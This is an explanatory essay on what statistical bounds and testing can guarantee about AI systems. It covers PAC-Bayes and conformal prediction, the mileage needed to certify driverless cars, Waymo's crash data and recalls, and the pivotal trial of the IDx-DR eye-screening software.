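PAC-Bayes bounds were the first to give useful figures for deep networks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The method asks how much information training had to put into the weights:

1. Before looking at the training data, the developer chooses a spread of plausible weights, *P*.
2. After training, she chooses a second spread, *Q*, by adding random noise to the trained weights.
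3. She calculates KL(*Q*‖*P*), a number that grows as *Q* moves away from *P* or becomes narrower.
4. She measures *ê*, the average training error of networks with weights drawn from *Q*.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average true error of those networks is at most

*ê* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(*m*/δ)) ÷ (2(*m* − 1))),

where *m* is the number of training cases.

With 50,000 training cases, a training error of 3% and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate is about 10% if KL is 500, about 25% if it is 5,000, and over 300% if it is a million. KL can stay small when the network still works after a lot of noise is added to its weights, because training then didn't need to set them precisely. Unlike capacity, KL depends on what the network learned from the labels, so the random-label experiment does not make these bounds useless.

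Dziugaite and Roy adjusted the noise to make the bound as small as possible. They applied the method to networks, some with millions of weights, trained on tens of thousands of handwritten digits sorted into two groups. The bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%. This was an achievement, since guessing would be wrong half the time and earlier bounds for such networks guaranteed nothing. But held-out data gave a bound of about 3% for the same task. The PAC-Bayes bound also applies to a network that draws new random weights each time it runs, whereas a hospital would buy one with fixed weights.

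The gap had narrowed by late 2026 but not closed. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, claims a bound of 8.78% on the error of a network with 4.2 million weights. The network's measured error was 0.82%, so even if the proof is correct, the bound is more than ten times the measured error. According to a review of the field in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary held-out test.

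The guarantee may also apply to a different network from the one people want to use. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first useful bounds for language models by heavily compressing models with over 800 million parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended such bounds to models with 70 billion parameters and reported that the earlier compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

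### A bound that ignores the weights

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a different route in *Escaping Parameter Space*. Just before a network gives its answer, it has turned each picture into a list of numbers. Their method looks up the training pictures with the most similar lists and takes a vote among their labels. The bound on the network's error is the sum of three parts, each with a statistical margin:

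- how often the vote is wrong on pictures kept out of training;
- how often the vote and the network disagree;
- how often the network's answers change when part of the training data is left out.

This guarantees an error rate of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. At its closest on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8.0 percentage points above the measured error. The calculation already uses the 10,000 standard test pictures, but not their labels. With the labels, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.4 points, so a developer who has labelled test cases should use them.

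The method is more useful for explanation. When Göring and colleagues stopped a network from grouping pictures of the same class, it still fitted all its training labels but could no longer generalise. This is evidence that the grouping causes good performance, at least in those networks.

They also claim that their guarantees extend to distribution shift. For one set of pretrained features, the vote had a guaranteed error of at most 23.1% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of pictures in the same classes. But they calculated the second figure from labelled ImageNet-V2 pictures, and nobody could have derived it from the first. A hospital that wanted a guarantee before its patients or scanner changed would need to derive the new figure from the old one.

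### What the theory of deep learning explains in 2026

In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) writes that theory lagged far behind practice for much of the past fifteen years. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that theory is catching up. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe training as physics describes motion. They collect results that theory has explained, or at least shown to follow regular patterns, and list open questions.

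| Topic | Progress so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Networks simplified to linear layers learn the strongest patterns first, and the mathematics shows why | Whether real networks minimise any precise kind of complexity |
| Performance | Error measures fall along a predictable curve as data, computing and network size grow | Why the curve has this shape, and what sets its steepness |
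| Training settings | Developers can tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one | Whether theory can remove the need for tuning |
| Stability of training | Theory explains why the steepness of the error surface levels off | Why it rises, and how it affects results on new data |
| Data | Pictures, sound and text share some statistical patterns | A theory of natural data that predicts what a network will learn |

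The result on stability is an example of what these researchers mean by an explanation. Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and its training error is *cw*²/2, where *c* measures how sharply the error curves upwards. Each training step with step size η changes *w* to (1 − η*c*)*w*. If *c* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots zero by more than the last. In real networks trained on all their data at every step, the corresponding measure of curvature rises to about 2/η, or 200 for a step size of 0.01, and stays near it. Researchers can now predict this closely, but a carmaker can't use the result to work out which pedestrians the network will miss.

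The paper's claims about safety are aims. Simon and colleagues want the theory to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They argue that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that theory could identify the variables that matter. They also expect it to support research into what the parts of a trained network do. The practical benefits they report so far are tuning that takes less compute, better training methods and better planning of large training runs.

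Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to strict limits on the worst case. This is a sensible choice for a science, because worst-case bounds have explained little about real networks. But a successful theory might then predict that a tool will misread 3% of scans without giving any limit on the error rate for a particular group of patients. They also expect the theory to break down for many small or specialised networks, and these are likely to include some medical tools.

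Some existing theorems sound more reassuring than they should because they guarantee that training will converge but don't limit errors in use. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) mentions self-driving vehicles among the reasons for wanting guarantees about learned systems, and explains a proof that the standard training method converges for nearly all the functions that developers use. The networks in the random-label experiment also finished training successfully, but they were useless on new pictures.

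### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee without requiring a theory of why a network works. For a medical case, it gives a set of possible diagnoses rather than one. The set contains the true diagnosis at a chosen average rate, called the coverage.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses who played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.

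1. Run the network on each of the 99 patients and note the probability it gives to the true diagnosis.
2. Subtract that probability from 1 to get a score. A high score means that the truth surprised the network.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

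If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis to which the network assigns a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for chronic lung disease and 5% for everything else, the doctor sees "pneumonia or heart failure".

To prove this, we rank the new patient's score, calculated for her true diagnosis, together with the 99 others. If she comes from the same source as the other patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% chance of happening.

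The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the lists get longer. A list of every disease would always include the correct diagnosis, but it would be useless to a doctor. A hospital should therefore ask how long the lists are as well as how often they include the correct diagnosis.

The 90% is also an average over different possible groups of calibration patients. A hospital that calibrates once with 99 patients will usually have a true coverage between 83% and 95%. With 999 patients, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

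### Why 90% overall is not 90% for each patient

The guarantee averages over patients too. Suppose the lists contain the truth for only 50% of the patients in one group, which makes up a tenth of the total, and for 94.4% of everyone else. The overall coverage is

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%.

The hospital has kept its promise, even though the tool includes the right answer no more than half the time for a tenth of its patients.

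If the hospital knows which group is at risk and has enough confirmed cases from it, it can calibrate that group separately and get 90% coverage for it. To protect groups that nobody has identified, it can raise the coverage target for all patients. With 99% coverage, the lists omit the correct answer for 1% of patients. Even if all of those patients belong to one group that makes up a tenth of the total, the lists still cover 90% of that group. With only 99 calibration cases, however, the threshold for 99% coverage is the largest score among them, so the lists may become very long. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2019 that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better than this for every group of a given size.

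No method can guarantee exactly 90% for every individual patient and still be useful. If a woman's combination of age, test results and scan has never occurred before, the calibration data would look the same whether patients exactly like her had pneumonia or heart failure. A method that guaranteed 90% in both situations would have to list each of these diseases at least 90% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to every other possible disease. Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012 for measurements that can vary continuously.

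A guarantee for an individual patient requires an assumption about how patients resemble one another, for example that a small difference in blood pressure rarely changes the diagnosis. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on medical knowledge as well as data, and a reviewer has to judge whether that knowledge is right.

### What a guarantee needs when patients change

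The proof for conformal prediction fails if new patients come from a different source, as often happens when a diagnostic tool moves to another hospital. Researchers have extended the method to cover some changes, but each extension needs information that the original data don't contain.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to weight calibration cases differently. If 20% of the calibration patients are over 70 and 40% of the new hospital's patients are, each older patient counts double and each younger one counts for 0.75. This works if the hospital knows how the mix of patients has changed, and if patients with the same measurements still have the same chance of each disease. It doesn't work for kinds of patients missing from the calibration data, because there are no cases to weight.

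In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adjusting the threshold during use, making the lists longer after each miss and slightly shorter after each success. Their method keeps long-run average coverage near 90% even if the source of patients changes in unexpected ways. The hospital must learn the true diagnosis soon after each prediction, but biopsy results can take weeks. Patients who arrive just after a change may also get much worse coverage before the method adjusts.

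A developer can instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. If the shift alters the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, coverage falls from 90% to no less than 85%. This follows mathematically, but someone has to justify the 5-point limit before seeing the new patients. For a safety case, that justification would need at least as much scrutiny as the calibration.

### Good networks that no algorithm can find

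Mathematicians have also studied whether a computer can find a good network when one exists. Much of this work concerns image reconstruction, in which software turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture. An MRI scan is faster if the machine takes fewer measurements and a network fills in what is missing.

In 2022, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that there are reconstruction problems for which accurate and stable networks exist but no training algorithm can produce one to a given precision. For any whole number *K* greater than 2, they showed that some class of problems has all three of these properties:

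- No algorithm can find a network that is correct to *K* digits with a probability above one half, even if it may make random choices.
- Some algorithm can reach *K* − 1 digits, but only with an unlimited supply of training data.
- Some algorithm can reach *K* − 2 digits with a limited amount of data.

More data or faster computers do not remove the barrier at *K* digits, which arises because a computer reads its input to a finite number of decimals. Suppose a program must find the *x* and *y* that satisfy *ax* + *by* = 1 and make |*x*| + |*y*| as small as possible, where *a* and *b* are close to 1. The answer is near (1, 0) if *a* is larger and near (0, 1) if *b* is larger. When *a* and *b* agree in every decimal the program has read, it can't tell which answer is right. The program can read more decimals, but it has to stop somewhere, and its answer will then be wrong for some pair of numbers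 that begins with the same digits. Some reconstruction methods solve much larger problems of this kind.

Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok reached a related conclusion, also in 2022, by treating digital hardware as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They showed that, for certain classes of reconstruction problems, no algorithm can solve every case to any desired accuracy. In further work, they found that an idealised machine calculating with exact real numbers could solve a large class of these problems. The difficulty therefore comes partly from digital computing, not only from neural networks.

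The theorems show that no single algorithm succeeds on every problem in a class, and mathematicians chose some of those problems because they are hard. A particular hospital scanner may never have to solve one, and a picture may be useful with fewer correct digits, so the theorems do not imply that the scanner produces false pictures. Colbrook and his colleagues also described conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks for reconstruction. The theorems do not cover the separate task of deciding whether a finished picture shows a tumour.

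A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so a network that reconstructs every scan well may exist, but more training will not necessarily find it. A manufacturer therefore has to show that the network it trained is accurate and stable, for example by checking that small tumours do not disappear from the reconstructed image when the measurements contain a little noise.

### How to settle the dispute over theory

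For a finished network and an unchanged source of cases, learning theory currently adds very little to a held-out test. People who rely on measured results can accept all of the theory and still question its usefulness. The dispute is about whether theory can give a warning that the test can't, and an experiment could decide that.

An independent body could collect labelled scans from hospitals with new equipment and different patients. Theorists would receive the network, its training data and the new scans, but not the labels. They would have to publish a predicted error rate for each hospital, with a margin, before anyone revealed the labels. The organisers would compare these predictions with the old test result and with simple rules of thumb. The organisers should also include some networks that had memorised random labels, since a theory that couldn't detect such networks from the training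 data would be missing something basic.

Suppose a tool's error rate was 2% in the old test, and the theory predicted 9% at a new hospital where the actual rate was 10%. If the theory's predictions were repeatedly this close, for changes the theorists had not chosen, regulators would have good reason to require such predictions before a tool moved to a new site. If no theory beat the rules of thumb after several rounds, regulators should require a new local test for each move, and treat theory as a way to build better networks but not as evidence for approving them. The experiment would not produce a worst-case guarantee, because the next hospital might differ in a way that none of the earlier ones did.

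## What road testing can show about driverless cars

A carmaker can test a driverless car in real traffic and count its crashes. This works well for minor crashes, which are common, but deaths are so rare that a car twice as dangerous as a human driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering 20 million miles without killing anyone.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal failure on every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, engineers want to know how high *p* could still be, so they look for the value at which such a run would be a 5% fluke:

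(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The pedestrian detector had no misses in 30,000 encounters, so its bound was one in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

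### How many miles a test would take

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, its makers would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

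Measuring the death rate takes far longer, because the random error in a count of *x* deaths is about √*x*. To know the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the makers would have to wait for (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

| What the makers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
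| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving the distances in the last row would give the makers an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect. For cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, the level at which Kalra and Groves would begin sales, the same formula gives about 51 billion miles. Road tests could therefore never confirm before sales began that a car had reached that level, at least when safety is measured by deaths.

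Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, largely because of better cars, and could fall further during a long test. They conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies.

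### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one such computer would run for over a million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

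They also asked whether finding and fixing bugs would reach the required reliability sooner, using failure data from six experimental programs to project how quickly each would improve. Even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal operation, removing the last bug that mattered would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of belief. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is then

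*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

Judged only by its test record, a program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first watch a billion of them, so most of the confidence in a very reliable system must come from what people knew before the test. The two researchers found the usual sources of such knowledge disappointing too. For example, if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives it only an 11-in-12 chance of succeeding again.

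The safety target for driverless cars is easier to test than the one for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in roughly 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, about 270 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single catastrophic failure condition. A large fleet of cars can eventually test for a rate that high, but no aircraft maker could test for 10⁻⁹.

### Counting what people knew before the test

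The rule of three uses only the miles driven. Conservative Bayesian inference can include earlier evidence without exaggerating it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND problem. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers explains that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so it makes sense to ask how much road testing adds to what people could already claim about its safety.

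The assessor makes one main statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Ordinary Bayesian methods would also require her to divide the other 10% among all the worse possibilities, which she has no good way to do. The conservative method assumes the division least favorable to the car. Here, that means putting the whole 10% on a death rate just above the acceptable limit, because a car with that rate is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

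The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If *p* is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by e^((*p* − ε)*n*). She therefore needs

*n* = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who was only 10% sure at the start would need 476 million.

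The reduction in test miles depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That would justify some confidence, but being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement is a very strong claim about a car that has yet to enter traffic. The method also requires far more driving once people have died. In one example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, while RAND's method requires 5 billion.

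Poor records can undermine even a cautious safety assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log records a failure but not which kind it was, an assessor who tries to be cautious may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Before the test begins, a regulator should therefore decide what the cars will record.

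### What a large fleet has changed

RAND's estimate of 12.5 years is based on a fleet of 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400 years.

Waymo's fleet is smaller than that but already far larger than RAND's fleet of 100 cars. It had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. RAND's fleet would have needed more than four and a half years to drive the roughly 100 million miles that Waymo's added in those six months. At that pace, Waymo's total would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026 but would take about 42 more years to reach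 8.8 billion.

Waymo drove most of these miles as a taxi service, so they were not test miles in the sense RAND meant. A large fleet gathers evidence sooner, but much of it still comes after the decision to deploy.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers have compared its cars with human drivers in several peer-reviewed papers. Over 7.1 million miles, the cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers. A 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 paper also compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. Its method can't measure crash rates, but its findings on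 intersections are consistent with those of the Waymo study.

Waymo now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The table shows how many of its cars were in each kind of crash, whoever was at fault, and how many would be expected at the human benchmark rate over the same distance. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Kind of crash | Predicted for human drivers | Waymo |
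|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 58 | 3 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Someone had any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, up from 94% in March, comes from the top row. Because it is based on only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, where about ten would be expected at the human benchmark rate. By the rule of three, their rate there is at most 0.045 per million miles, compared with 0.15 for human drivers.

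Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is much too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all five areas where the company makes the comparison. Rear-end collisions fell least and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The predicted figures come from police records, and Waymo adjusts them in several steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where it operates.
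2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to compare.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

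It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

Waymo chooses these steps itself, and the correction for unreported injuries makes its result look better. Without that correction, the human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower, compared with 82% lower with the correction.

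*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who are arguably closer to a taxi's real competition. Waymo had a lower crash rate than these drivers, though over only about a million miles. Cruise, a rival company, had a much higher rate, so one company's result is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

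The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims for Waymo's driverless cars over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

The most serious dispute is over which human drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the new UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In the earlier invented example, the average driver had 1.9 times the risk of a careful one. If that ratio held here, Waymo would still have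 about 66% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers, and 90% fewer serious ones. A regulator would need a measured ratio to make this comparison.

Critics can also object that a driverless taxi has one fewer person to injure, and sometimes carries nobody. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they open have fallen by the same 82%. This answers the objection well for injuries in general. Waymo concedes that it does not fully adjust for time of day, which matters because crash rates are higher late at night, and that it lacks data on how much people drive at each hour.

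### What the record says about deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would therefore only just support the claim that Waymo's cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo does not list deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough to detect a difference.

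The national rate is also a poor comparison because it covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets, and it counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. A fair comparison would use the rate for the streets where the taxis drive.

The record includes at most three fatal crashes, because its count of three serious crashes includes any that were fatal. The count of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out until it has obtained the police report.

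Waymo's researchers have also used simulations to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced a driver who had been responding to someone else. Removing drivers who drink, text or speed could plausibly greatly reduce deaths. But the study only uses crashes that people caused, so it can't show deaths that only a driverless car would cause. Nobody yet knows whether Waymo has reduced deaths, or by how much.

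### School buses and closed lanes

While Waymo's crash figures were improving, regulators were investigating the same fleet for dangerous behaviour that rarely ended in a crash.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December, and said it had finished updating their software in November.

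The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it, and schools close for the summer. To apply the rule of three, NHTSA would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met since March.

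Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo recorded eight incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one car drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

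*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The recall over closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. None of the incidents behind it caused a collision or an injury, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy. The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signal, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for that problem on 6 November.

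### What an average crash rate certifies

Waymo's crash figures and California's finding of an "imminent hazard" can both be accurate. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count. The comparison excludes freeways, so the closed-lane incidents would not have appeared in it even if someone had died.

Suppose Waymo did include freeways, and each entry into a closed lane had a one-in-100 chance of seriously injuring a road worker, a figure invented for this example. The eleven entries would add 0.11 to an expected total of three serious crashes, and the reduction would fall from 94.8% to 94.6%. The average would barely change, even though the people working in those lanes would face a serious danger.

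The average therefore shows that, over the recorded miles and on those streets, Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human-driven ones. A city council can conclude from it that the taxis have probably prevented many injuries. It gives little assurance about uncommon situations or a new type of road. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another, which a taxi company must do when it moves from city streets to freeways. Waymo partly accepts this, since it uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

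The rule of three also holds only if failures are independent. Three of the eleven closed-lane incidents happened on one day, and the San Francisco power cut stopped many cars at once. When one cause can affect the whole fleet, ten million miles on ordinary days are weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that, strictly, a test supports a claim only about the software version tested. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions. The company pools the miles because smaller samples give less certain results, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it can hide a recent decline.

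Littlewood and Strigini explain why even a repair is risky. A failed repair may leave the old fault in place, as Waymo's school-bus update apparently did to some extent, or add a new one. There is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from the repair.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record survives an update. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that the first assessor needed. The number of extra miles now depends on how sure she is that the new version is no worse:

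| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed in total, because the assessor starts from a much weaker belief about the new version. She was 90% sure from the start that the old version was extremely safe, but she believes only that the new one is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of miles driven in autumn and winter, which an assessor can't automatically count towards spring and summer.

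A large fleet makes some of this easier. If each release stays in use for two months, Waymo's fleet would drive about 34 million miles on it at the pace of early 2026. If there were no serious crash in that time, the rate would be below 0.09 per million miles by the rule of three, less than half the human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo could therefore show within two months that a single release had a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. For deaths, the same mileage would rule out only rates more than eight times the national one.

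### What would settle how much testing is enough

The number of test miles a regulator should demand after an update depends mainly on how far it can trust the company's confidence in the new version. In the table, the difference between 99% and 80% confidence changes the requirement by about 150 million miles. The choice between those figures is currently a matter of opinion, but regulators could measure how reliable a company's confidence is.

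Before each update, the company would file its probability that the new version is no worse than the old one on named outcomes, such as injury crashes and school-bus violations. After two months, an independent body would compare the versions. If a company correctly claimed 99% for each of 50 updates, the chance that three or more turned out worse would be only about 1.4%. A regulator that found three could stop accepting the 99% claims and demand the test miles it would require for a lower probability. At Waymo's present rate, two months of driving would produce only about 22 injury crashes, enough to reveal a version that was twice as dangerous but not one that was 10% worse.

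Rare situations need a separate test, which could be done before release. On a closed track, a company could stage 3,000 varied encounters with stopped school buses, 3,000 with closed lanes and 3,000 with officers directing traffic. If the cars made no mistakes and the staged scenes resembled real ones, the rule of three would put the failure rate in each situation below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Regulators would then compare these results with violations per encounter on the road. If the two agreed over several releases and several companies, regulators could set the number of staged encounters a car must pass before it carries passengers. If cars kept passing on the track but failing on the road, more staged tests would not help, and regulators would have to limit each new version to a few cars at first and allow more only as that version's road record grew.

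## How test results hold up in medical diagnosis

Diagnostic errors are much easier to count than fatal crashes. Researchers needed 900 patients to measure the accuracy of the first diagnostic AI that American regulators allowed to work without a doctor, whereas measuring a car's death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The harder problems in medicine are that a tool may do worse in a new hospital and that an accurate tool may not make patients healthier.

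### IDx-DR, tested before release

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the eye exams that doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that lets an ordinary clinic do the first check. A staff member photographs both eyes, and without a doctor looking at the pictures, the software reports within seconds whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

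*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the FDA to authorise the system. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the manufacturer access to it until the data were final. Staff at ten primary care practices photographed patients' eyes after four hours' training, and none had done so before. Expert photographers then took better pictures of the same patients' eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those pictures without seeing the software's results.

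Of the 900 people who enrolled in 2017, 819 had results that the researchers could fully analyse. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjustments planned in advance, the first share, called sensitivity, was 87.2%, and the second, called specificity, was 90.7%.

Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA before the trial. But with only 198 cases of disease, the 95% range for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The formal test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers also calculated that sensitivity would still be 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all 40 people for whom the Wisconsin centre had no complete grading.

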